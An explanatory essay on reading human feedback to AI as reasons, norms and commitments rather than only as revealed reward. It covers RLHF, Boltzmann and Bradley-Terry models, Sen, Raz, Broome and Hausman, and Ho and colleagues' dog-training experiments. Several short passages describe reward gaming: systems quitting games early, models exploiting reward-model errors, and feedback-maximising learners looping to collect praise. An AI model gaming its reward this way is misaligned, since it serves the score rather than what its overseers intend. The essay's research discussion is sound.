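# Human feedback to AI as reasons, norms and commitments, not only choices that reveal reward

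## What does it mean to read human feedback as a choice that reveals reward?

Human feedback in AI is anything a person does that developers use to train a system, such as giving a rating, choosing between two answers, making a correction, leaving a comment or pressing the off switch. Developers depend on it because they want an assistant to have many qualities that are hard to write down but fairly easy to recognise, such as tact or a sense of what is relevant. But a thumbs-down comes with no explanation, so developers have to decide what it is evidence of before they can train a system on it.

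The standard answer treats a thumbs-down as a choice. The person could have responded differently, so this response must have seemed better to them. Economists call this idea revealed preference, meaning that a person's choices show what they prefer, though some philosophers and economists deny that they do. AI training uses a mathematical version, in which feedback reveals how much "reward" a person assigns to each thing the system might do. But people also give feedback to enforce a rule, to state that something is wrong, to look good to others, or because they have changed their minds. Whether the mathematics can account for those motives depends on its details.

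### Reward functions, reward models and RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, with higher being better. For chess, the rule can be as short as one point for a win. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the rule would be for a household robot or a car in a busy city. They also collect cases in which hand-written rules backfired, including systems that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

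Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the scoring rule from people instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual three stages for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers that people wrote. Next, raters (people who judge AI outputs, whether paid or ordinary users) compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward people would assign to an output. Often this is itself a language model in which developers have swapped the word-producing layer for one that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first-stage model so that its answers score higher on

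average reward − τ × (distance from the first-stage model)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model may drift towards odd outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues illustrate a comparison with a question about who is president of South Africa. One system answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The comparison records only that the second answer beat the first. Only other comparisons can show whether it won because of the correct name or the caution. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same assumption about how raters choose.

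### The reward-rational choice model

That assumption is a special case of a broader one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argued that many kinds of feedback, including some that look nothing like comparisons, fit a single scheme. They had robots in mind, but an email can illustrate the steps.

A user asks an assistant to draft an email telling a client that a project will be late. The draft includes a sentence revealing that a colleague is ill. The user deletes the sentence and sends the rest.

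The first element is the option set, meaning the things the user could have done. Here the user could delete the sentence or leave it. Nobody gave the user a list of options, so the set is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a modeller can guess an implicit set wrongly.

Reward depends on what the AI does, but the user's choice is a keystroke. So the model needs a grounding function, which maps each of the user's options to a behaviour of the AI. Deleting the sentence maps to the assistant writing the email without it, and leaving the sentence maps to the assistant writing the email with it.

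Then comes a formula for how likely each option is, given a reward function r. Write c for the option the person chose and ψ(c) for the behaviour it stands for:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. This is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β (beta) is a rationality parameter. The person picks at random when β = 0 and picks the best option almost every time when β is large.

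Suppose β is 1 and there are two hypotheses about the user. Under the first, disclosure lowers the user's reward by 2 units, so the email has reward −2 with the sentence and 0 without it. The formula then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, that the user deletes the sentence. Under the second, the user is indifferent, so both emails have the same reward and the probability is 0.50.

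The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis after the choice is proportional to its probability before the choice, multiplied by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, "disclosure costs 2 units" rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 0.64, and "indifferent" falls to about 0.36. A second, independent deletion would raise the first hypothesis to about 0.76.

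These figures depend on guesses about the user. If the user could also rewrite the sentence as "a colleague is away", with no penalty on either hypothesis, the same deletion would have a probability of 0.47 on the first hypothesis and 0.33 on the second, and would raise the probability of the first only to 0.58. Increasing β also has a limited effect, because an indifferent user with only the original two options would delete the sentence half the time. Even if the user were perfectly rational, a single deletion could then raise the probability of the first hypothesis to no more than two thirds.

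Edits like this one are already used as training data. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) treat a user's edit to a draft as showing that the user prefers the edited text to the original. They assume that users turn worse drafts into better ones more often than the reverse, in a fixed ratio, and derive a choice formula of the same form as the one above. Their experiments covered email writing and summarising, on tasks adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). A language model simulated the user, following a hidden list of preferences such as a respectful tone or a professional greeting. Training on the edits could reduce how much the simulated user edited later. But because this user was built to edit according to preferences, the experiments cannot show that real people edit for that reason.

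### Fitting other feedback to the formula

The deletion was a correction to a text. Jeon and colleagues analyze about ten kinds of feedback in the same way, changing only the option set and the grounding. Four of these kinds matter most here.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Each stands for itself |
| Correction, such as pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
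| Praise or blame | +1 or −1 | Praise: what the robot did. Blame: what the person expected it to do |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Press: what the robot did so far, then standing still. Leave alone: the rest of the planned path |

Under this scheme, a robot can learn about reward even from a signal as sparse as a press of its off switch. The scheme treats someone who hits the button in a panic as having compared two futures and preferred the one in which the robot stands still, so the robot should infer that its plan had a very low reward.

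Praise and blame were harder to interpret as choices. Jeon and colleagues read blame as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected, whereas a naive system would treat +1 and −1 as the reward itself. They cite studies in which people praised and blamed a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. Their reading is a substantive claim about people, and it leaves no separate place for blame as a penalty for breaking a rule or as a message that the act was wrong.

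Where there are only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. RLHF commonly uses it with β set to 1. Training a reward model on it amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer changes no prediction. Choices alone also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards. For example, a careful user (β = 2) who loses 1 unit of reward by disclosure deletes the sentence as often as a more erratic user (β = 1) who loses 2 units.

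### Why researchers still use it

This approach is appealing partly because one formula covers many kinds of feedback. If a person gives a demonstration in training, later makes some corrections and then switches the robot off, a modeller can multiply the three probabilities, provided each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. The formula also lets a modeller compare how informative different kinds of feedback are. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, when it knew little, and from comparisons later on.

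The Boltzmann model is also convenient. The full Bayesian update is often intractable, as Jeon and colleagues admit, because it means weighing every possible reward function. Practitioners usually look for the single reward function that fits the feedback best. The Boltzmann model makes this easier because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, it gives a closed formula for each choice and for the gradients that training needs. There are also theoretical reasons to use it. The model follows if people perceive the value of each option with a certain kind of random error. Jeon and colleagues also derive it as the model that assumes the least about a person beyond the fact that their choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, nevertheless thought the main reason for using such simple models was that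 they keep learning tractable.

Researchers still use the model despite that complaint. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, put demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections into Jeon and colleagues' framework to test which narrows down the reward function most. Demonstrations did so with five queries of each kind, but comparisons did with unlimited queries. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer one shared reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They credit Jeon and colleagues with the unifying view but find that it gives no scalable method on its own, and they write separate formulas for ratings and stops. Their formula for stops makes a stop more likely as the robot's errors accumulate. This relaxes the single formula a little but keeps the single reward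 function behind all the feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still call the Boltzmann assumption standard, though they let β vary between comparisons.

Commercial developers still collect the kind of data the model was designed for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers for "preference selection", and Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the training materials for Gemini. Companies can use other formulas to model preferences, but Bradley-Terry is the usual one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common way to train a reward model, but cautions that instructions, time pressure and culture influence raters' judgments.

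People disagree about how much using the Bradley-Terry model commits someone to. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), presents it as a local approximation that makes no claim that human values are literally a single number. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as resting on a strong assumption that one reward determines what people prefer. Both can be right, because an engineer may disbelieve the assumption and still build a system that learns from feedback only through it. This does little harm where the model's errors are random, since they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Systematic errors do not cancel out, and the deleted sentence shows where they might come from.

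### What else the deletion could mean

The calculation compared two guesses about how bad disclosure is for the user. Someone might delete that sentence for other reasons, which lead to different behaviour later.

Perhaps the workplace has a rule against passing on colleagues' medical details. Such a rule is a norm, a shared standard about what may, must or must not be done, which people uphold by approval and disapproval. Now suppose the next client will extend a deadline only on hearing about the illness, and the extension is worth 3 units to the user. If disclosure only lowers the user's reward by 2 units, leaving the sentence in now brings a net gain of 1, and the chance of deletion under the Boltzmann model is 0.27. Someone following the rule deletes the sentence anyway, objects when a co-worker sends one like it, and stops deleting such sentences if the firm repeals the rule.

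Or the user may judge that disclosure is wrong, whatever the firm's rules say. If asked why, the user might say that the colleague spoke in confidence. That is a reason, a consideration that counts for or against an act and that a person can cite to justify what they do. If this explanation is right, the user will keep making the deletions after the firm repeals its rule, and will also delete things the rule never mentioned, such as a colleague's divorce. The user will stop deleting mentions of the illness once the colleague has told everyone about it, because the reason no longer applies.

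A commitment here is a basis for acting that can lead a person to choose against their own welfare or wants. A user who gives up the extension to act on the rule or the judgment has a commitment in this sense. A promise to the colleague would also be one.

The user may also have made the choice simply because a manager was watching. If so, the user would leave the same sentence in the next draft when working alone, even though neither the rule nor anything the colleague has said had changed.

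Finally, the user may have changed their mind since last month, when they left similar sentences in. If so, the record should show a break that no new rule or audience accounts for, and the user, shown last month's emails, should now want those sentences out as well. If the user kept ten such sentences and then deleted ten, the standard method, which fits a Boltzmann model with one fixed reward function, would infer that the user is indifferent to disclosure, though they may not have been indifferent at any point in either month.

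One deletion barely distinguishes any of this from a simple cost. If a rule-follower slips one time in twenty, the deletion had a probability of 0.95 under the rule and 0.88 under the cost of 2 units. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the deletion, the rule now has a probability of 0.52 and the cost 0.48. Telling them apart requires later emails in which the rule, the audience or the stakes have changed. A defender of the model can add the rule, the audience and the date to the reward function, but someone has to know to include them.

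## Why do some philosophers and economists deny that choices reveal preferences?

The email user who gave up a deadline extension and kept quiet about a colleague's illness may have wanted that extension badly. An observer who sees only the deletion could easily conclude that the extension mattered little. The economist Amartya Sen argued for decades against this kind of inference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objected to economists who used a single ranking to represent what people choose, what they want and what is good for them, as though these could never differ.

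### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. A person who feels ill on learning that someone is being tortured has sympathy, and acting to stop the torture also relieves their own distress. A person who feels no worse for knowing about it, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something, has commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a theory in which people pursue their own welfare, since other people's suffering can lower that welfare. Commitment does not fit, because the person may act and end up worse off.

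Sen also told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. When asked, he says he would have taken the small one, and the second boy replies that he then has nothing to complain about. Sen thought this reply would succeed if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have been content with it. But the boy's anger suggests that he would have made the same choice out of commitment, because it was the decent thing to do, while still wanting the large apple.

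It is unclear whether commitment separates choice only from personal welfare or also from preference. Sen claimed in 1977 that it separates choice from personal welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) goes further and describes commitment as choosing an outcome that one does not subjectively prefer. Most economists can accept the claim about welfare, but the claim about preference threatens revealed preference. That claim needs more support than an account of people's motives, because an economist can answer that motives do not matter as long as a person's choices are consistent.

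### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In the best-known example, a dinner guest takes an apple when two remain in the fruit bowl but politely goes without when only one is left.

This breaks a condition that most theories of rational choice share. If a person chooses an option from a larger set, they should also choose it from any smaller set, drawn from the larger one, that still contains it. The fastest runner in the world, if she is Kenyan, must also be the fastest runner in Kenya. The guest's choices go like this:

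1. The larger set is {nothing, apple A, apple B}, and the guest chooses apple A.
2. The smaller set is {nothing, apple A}, and both of its members belong to the larger set.
3. Since the guest chose apple A from the larger set, the condition requires the guest to choose apple A from the smaller one.
4. From the smaller set, the guest chooses nothing.

No ranking of the three options can produce both choices. If the guest picks apple A from the larger set, apple A must rank at least as high as taking nothing. But if the guest takes nothing when apple A is the only apple left, taking nothing must rank above apple A. A reward function also ranks the options, by assigning them numbers, so it can't produce both choices either.

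The Boltzmann model lets the guest make random mistakes, but this does not help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that under this model the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose the guest takes a last apple one time in twenty, but when there are two apples, takes each 45% of the time and neither 10% of the time. The odds of taking apple A against taking nothing are then 1 to 19 when it is the only apple and 4.5 to 1 when there are two. A model fitted only to dinners with one apple would predict that the guest, offered two, takes neither about nine times in ten. A model fitted to equal numbers of both dinners would predict that the guest takes a last apple 39% of the time and one of two apples 56% of the time, when the true figures are 5% and 90%.

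Yet there is nothing odd about the guest. Anyone who knows the rule about last apples could predict both choices.

### Reasons that rule out other reasons

One could say that the guest weighs the pleasure of the apple against the rudeness of taking it and decides that the rudeness matters more. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that rules and promises often work differently. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he described a man called Colin who has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about his education. Colin must decide whether to send the boy to an expensive school. If he does, he will have to keep his job and won't be able to write the book he longs to write. The book is a reason against the school, and perhaps a good one, but the promise gives Colin what Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.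 Colin may still think about the book, as long as he doesn't base his decision on it.

Changing the stakes shows how this differs from ordinary weighing. In the email example, a penalty of 2 units for disclosure already made deletion unlikely when the extension was worth 3. If the extension were worth 10, the Boltzmann model would give a chance of deletion of about 0.0003. But a user who has promised the colleague never to use the illness for the firm's advantage deletes the sentence as reliably at 10 units as at 3.

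A modeller could imitate the promise's effect by raising the penalty for disclosure to 1,000, but the model would then predict silence even when the illness is contagious and the client had lunch with the colleague on Monday. Most people would speak up in that case, because the promise ruled out using the illness for gain but not protecting someone's health. An exclusionary reason rules out only certain kinds of consideration, whereas a single large penalty applies whatever the reason for disclosure.

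Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, offered a better version of this objection to Raz. He suggested treating exclusion as a special case of reweighting, in which a person gives some reasons a weight of zero. This would reproduce Colin's decision exactly, but we also need to explain what happens if Colin's wife releases him from the promise. The book then immediately counts as much as it did before he promised, although he wants it no more than he did while the promise held. A model in which the weights drop to zero when he promises and return when she releases him may be a good one, but it describes an exclusionary reason in terms of weights. It also means that, while the promise holds, Colin's choice of school is no evidence of how much he wants to write.

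### What an act expresses

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), questioned whether valuing something means ranking outcomes. On Anderson's account, people love their friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools, and each of these ways of valuing has its own standards for how to feel, deliberate and behave. An act is rational when it adequately expresses the right way of valuing whoever or whatever it concerns. The guest who leaves the last apple is showing consideration for the other people at the table. The guest values those people, and the apple matters only because of them.

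This leads to different predictions from a simple dislike of taking last apples. If everyone else at the table has said they hate apples, leaving the last one no longer shows them consideration, and the guest can eat it. In a household where leftover food insults the cook, the same considerate guest will finish the bowl. So people can express the same attitude through opposite choices, depending on local conventions, and someone who records only the choices will find no pattern in them.

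A thumbs-down can also express disapproval of something the user enjoyed. A user may laugh at a chatbot's cruel joke and want to hear another, but still mark it down because of the person it mocks.

Anderson's account is harder to apply than a ranking. An observer has to know the conventions, and people can be insincere or misread each other. The account also gives less clear guidance when love calls for one act and respect for another. And a defender of preferences can object that "showing consideration for the other guests" could simply be one of the outcomes the guest prefers.

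### Redescribing the outcome

That question leads to the most common reply to Sen. It holds that Sen described the options badly. Taking the last apple is rude, and taking one of two apples is not, so they are different outcomes even if the apple is the same. The guest's ranking is:

taking an apple and leaving another > taking nothing > taking the last apple

This ranking is consistent. The option the guest chose from the full bowl is not in the smaller set, so the condition on smaller sets does not apply. Describing the options this way is legitimate because people do care about manners, and a theory of choice ought to describe outcomes in terms of what the chooser cares about.

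Sen accepted much of this. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen imagined a garden party guest who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it. The guest can still be maximizing something if the outcome includes who chose and how. Sen called this a comprehensive outcome, as opposed to a culmination outcome, which covers only who ends up in which chair.

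Redescription works even better for another of Sen's cases, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this without any norm, by what the longer menu reveals about the host. The option "tea" changes from tea in a house that is probably free of drugs to tea in a house where people take cocaine. Similarly, the rater who compared two answers about the president of South Africa may have learned from the second answer that the first was out of date.

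Bossert and Suzumura propose a different solution to the apple case, one that keeps the original descriptions of the options. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a set of options and an option that the norm forbids people to choose from that set. Here the only pair bans choosing apple A from {nothing, apple A}. A person's choices count as rational, given the norm, if some ranking puts what they choose at least as high as every other *permitted* option. When one apple is left, the only permitted option is nothing, so the guest's restraint is no evidence that the guest prefers nothing to an apple. When there are two, everything is permitted, so taking an apple does show that the guest ranks it at least as high as nothing. The two choices therefore no longer contradict each other. Bossert and Suzumura also prove exactly which patterns of choice fit some ranking, given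 the norm.

Both repairs work for the guest. The trouble is that, without some restriction, they work for everyone.

### Broome's objection that redescription can make the theory empty

The philosopher John Broome made this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would choose staying at home over visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would choose Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, which standard theory forbids.

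Maurice can defend himself by splitting staying at home into two options, because it is comfortable when the alternative is Rome but cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, and home (instead of mountaineering), which is no longer circular.

Broome worried that anyone can explain away any circle of preferences by redescribing the options. For example, we could label every option with the set it came from, so that "apple A from a bowl of one" and "apple A from a bowl of two" are different things. If we then give a score of 1 to whatever the person chose from each set and 0 to everything else, every choice they have ever made maximizes their score. The same is true of someone who chooses by rolling dice. The scores also can't be used to predict what anyone will choose from a new set, because every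 option in it is a new option with no score.

Bossert and Suzumura's method has the same weakness if the modeller may invent the norm. The modeller could list every option the person did not choose as forbidden, and any behaviour would then count as rational obedience. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one option open in each set, though they add that they are not recommending arbitrary norms. Their theory has content because the norm is supposed to be external, meaning that the modeller has to learn it from something other than the choices it will be used to explain.

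Broome's own remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes if it is rational to mind cowardice, but not because one of the two days is a Tuesday. This requires somebody to judge which preferences are rational. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, first published in 1993, Broome used this point against moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference can be irrational, though some combinations can. If Broome is right, their position is unstable, because a rule about combinations excludes nothing until someone has ruled out some single preferences.

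Philosophers still disagree about whether redescribing outcomes can rescue decision theory. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* takes up Broome's worry and criticises such attempts. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, so judging whether the description is legitimate is not the theory's job. This seems a reasonable defence for someone checking their own choices, since they know what is relevant to them. It doesn't help an outsider who sees only the choices, because the outsider doesn't know what the person found relevant.

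An outsider can do without Broome's standard of what is *sensible* to mind if they have evidence of what this person does mind. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have built a formal theory on roughly this idea. But the outsider has to get that evidence from a source such as the person's explanations or the rules of the place where they live.

Another drawback of redescription is that it distinguishes between outcomes that no one can choose between. No single menu offers Maurice both "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering", or offers a guest both a last apple and an apple with another beside it. One can rank the two apples by comparing each with taking nothing, but only by assuming that taking nothing is the same outcome at both dinners. Under redescription it might not be, because refusing fruit from a well-stocked bowl could offend the host. So redescription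 can preserve the idea that people act on their preferences, but no choice could directly reveal some of those preferences.

### Hausman's reply that preferences already include moral reasons

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks Sen went wrong earlier, over the meaning of "preference". In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) notes that economists use preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, to explain and predict choices. If a woman's moral commitments influence what she does but her preferences leave them out, her preferences will not determine her choices. He concludes that preferences in economics must be total comparative evaluations, which take in everything a person regards as relevant, including morality.

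On this view, the polite guest prefers, all things considered, to go without the last apple, and the email user prefers silence to the extension. Both chose what they preferred, though they may well have chosen against their interests. Hausman illustrates how preferences and interests can differ with a woman who wants the Republicans to win the Senate while rightly believing that the result will make no difference to her. Sen's distinction between choice and welfare still holds, but the apparent gap between choice and preference comes from using "preference" too narrowly.

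This seems right as an account of how economists use the word, but it gives little support for inferring preferences from choices. Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". People act on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone who prefers x may choose y because they wrongly think x is unavailable, and a rater may mark down a correct answer because they wrongly think it is false. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as an opponent's next move in a game. And if preferences covered only the options in front of a person, the explanation of every choice would be that the person preferred it.

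Hausman also points out that whether someone prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether they have just eaten a large dinner, are on a diet or are wearing a good suit. A total evaluation that stays the same across contexts therefore has to rank complete states of the world. But no two choices involve the same complete states, so a choice made today has no bearing on tomorrow's unless we know which features mattered. Hausman treats this kind of ranking as an idealization that works tolerably well when the alternatives and the context are limited, as when someone picks from a short list of cars. A rater who compares two summaries of the same article for accuracy may be in a similarly limited situation, but a user who reacts to whatever a chatbot produces is not.

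Erik Angner disputes Hausman's definition in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) and argues that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. Their disagreement matters little for interpreting feedback, because even if Hausman is right, someone who knows that a user's total evaluation favours deleting the sentence about the illness still does not know whether the user is following the firm's rule or keeping a confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint about AI research. They think models of people should include the reasons that guide them, because preferences alone cannot capture all of human motivation.

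### Pettit's question about whose goals people pursue

Sen sometimes made the bolder claim that committed people may not be pursuing their own goals. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, admit that this looks like nonsense at first, because even a thorough altruist seems unable to pursue other people's goals without adopting them as their own.

Philip Pettit pressed this objection in the same symposium. He accepted that commitment can *change* a person's goals, as when a man comes to care about famine relief and acts on that new goal. But he did not accept that commitment can *displace* a person's goals, so that they act on somebody else's while keeping their own. On his view, to act is to pursue one's goals in light of one's beliefs. If a movement serves no goal of the person who makes it, it is hard to see why it would count as that person's action.

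Sen replied in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. An example from Sen's book *The Idea of Justice* (2009) shows what this could mean. A plane passenger is enjoying the sun in a window seat when the man in the next seat asks for the blind to be lowered so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that the man would do better to read the news, but lowers the blind anyway.

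If the passenger had adopted the neighbour's goal, one would expect them to help with it in other ways, such as lending a charger when the neighbour's battery runs low. But the passenger may have no interest in doing that. Pettit can answer that the passenger has a different goal, which is to grant small, reasonable requests. This answer is plausible, and it keeps the passenger an ordinary agent with their own goals. However, it is open to a milder form of Broome's objection, because anyone who has seen an act can always name a goal that fits it, and saying that the goal is the passenger's own does not identify it.

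An assistant that learns from the passenger will act differently depending on why it thinks they lowered the blind. If it infers that the passenger wants the neighbour to enjoy the game, it might look for more games. If it infers that the passenger grants small requests, it will lower the blind just as readily for someone who wants to sleep. The lowered blind fits both inferences, and the quickest way to decide between them would be to ask the passenger.

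## Do people use praise and punishment as incentives or as messages?

Unlike the passenger who lowered the blind, someone who gives an AI system a thumbs-up usually can't explain why. The thumbs-up may be an incentive, like the food a trainer gives a rat, or it may be a message that the system did the right thing. The difference matters a great deal when a task takes several steps, but it hardly matters for a single answer to a single question, because either way the system should give that answer again.

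In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used such a task to find out whether people use praise and punishment as incentives or as messages.

### Two ways to learn from a biscuit

Their first hypothesis was that people use feedback as reinforcement. A teacher of this kind chooses rewards and punishments so that a learner who collects as much reward as possible will end up behaving as the teacher wants. The learner tries to maximise

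f₀ + γ·f₁ + γ²·f₂ + …

where each f is the feedback for one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the learner cares about later feedback.

The second hypothesis was that people use feedback to communicate. The teacher marks steps as right or wrong and relies on the learner to work out the intended behaviour. The learner treats a biscuit only as evidence about what the teacher wants. It considers many possible target behaviours and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that would have led the teacher to give this feedback.

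The task was to teach a virtual dog to walk home without trampling the garden. The dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the house is in the top right corner. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are garden.

Suppose the owner gives the dog a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house and does nothing when it steps back. A dog that treats biscuits as signs will learn to go home. If the dog instead wants as many biscuits as possible, it will walk back and forth just outside the door, because going in earns one more biscuit and ends the game, while stepping back lets it earn another biscuit by stepping forward again, for ever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, going in is worth 1 biscuit and walking back and forth is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. This dog goes in only if γ is below about 0.62.

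This is a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in feedback. The owner could remove it by giving a biscuit only at the door, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain. But scolding every wrong step as strongly as the owner praises every right one would still leave a longer cycle. If the dog walks up, up, right, down, down, left, it takes three correct steps along the path, two wrong ones through the garden and one correct step out. Each lap earns four praises and two scoldings.

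A teacher offering incentives should avoid such cycles, or remove them once the dog starts to exploit them, while a teacher sending messages has no reason to worry about them.

### What people did with the dog

In the first experiment, people recruited online saw 24 separate dogs each take one step and responded to each dog. The response scale ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked whether a dog would welcome various mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. They counted a loop through the garden as a positive reward cycle only if the participant's own answers implied a net gain for the dog. Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one such cycle. With a treat scored as +1 and a shock as −1, the long loop earned the dog an average of 1.20.

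People might think of shocks and treats as incentives but of scolding and praise as messages, so mixing them on one scale could have muddled the result. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with two new groups of 40. One group could use only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), and the other could use only words. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

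Participants sent different messages, however. In the first experiment, 15 of them marked correct steps, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 marked permissible places, rewarding a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house, and punishing it for stepping into the garden. Neither hypothesis had predicted this. Few of the 16 had simply forgotten the goal, since most had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the route later. Whatever their plan, their feedback showed where the dog was allowed to be, which is closer to stating a rule than to ranking routes.

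### When the dog improves or responds

People who give feedback on 24 dogs that each take one step have no chance to correct a mistake. Ho and colleagues therefore had people train a single dog over several days. They programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got, then to walk the long loop on the last day. After two days of perfect behaviour, walking the loop still earned it an average of 0.67. After seven perfect days, in a version with 41 participants, it earned 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

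That second figure weakens the case for communication, since a teacher using incentives would also cut the rewards for each step once the dog had learned the route. But a teacher sending messages would naturally taper off too, because there is less to tell a dog that already knows the way. Participants were also still rewarding the correct steps along the path at the end.

The final three experiments, with 180 people in each, used learners that actually responded to feedback. Some learning algorithms maximised feedback, while others used it to infer the target behaviour. Participants believed that their bonus depended on how well the learner later performed alone. They taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that inferred the target reliably finished the task. Those that maximised feedback tended to go back and forth along the path to collect praise, and the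 better an algorithm was at maximising, the worse people were at training it. Yet participants did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any faster for these learners. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Every algorithm learned the task from simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong steps. Participants may have failed because they never worked out what was going wrong. If so, the experiments show what people do by default, but not what they would do if someone explained the problem. The default is still what matters to a developer, because few people who rate a chatbot know how it will use their ratings.

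*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides further evidence against treating feedback as a fixed reward for an act. In its experiment, people saw a virtual dog that had behaved badly, passably or well in earlier rounds. In the last round, every dog took the same first step, the start of a safe but slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people's average feedback for this step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good.

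MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback tracks an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the learner usually does. This explains why people praised the step when a bad dog took it and punished it when a good dog did. It explains less well why they punished the passable dog, which was doing exactly what it had done before, so its advantage should have been about zero. People may have been telling the dog that it ought to have improved by now.

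### Punishment that does no harm

People may teach this way because it suits human learners. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing clearly. If he had been writing for the praise, he should have drifted back to his old style once it stopped. He kept going because the praise had taught him that clear writing was good.

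If punishment is also a message, it should be able to work without hurting. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments that communicate something to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations prefer them. People also expected learning from a punishment to depend on how easily the learner could tell what the punisher meant. These expectations are what matter for predicting the feedback people will give, but they don't show that harmless punishments change behaviour just as well.

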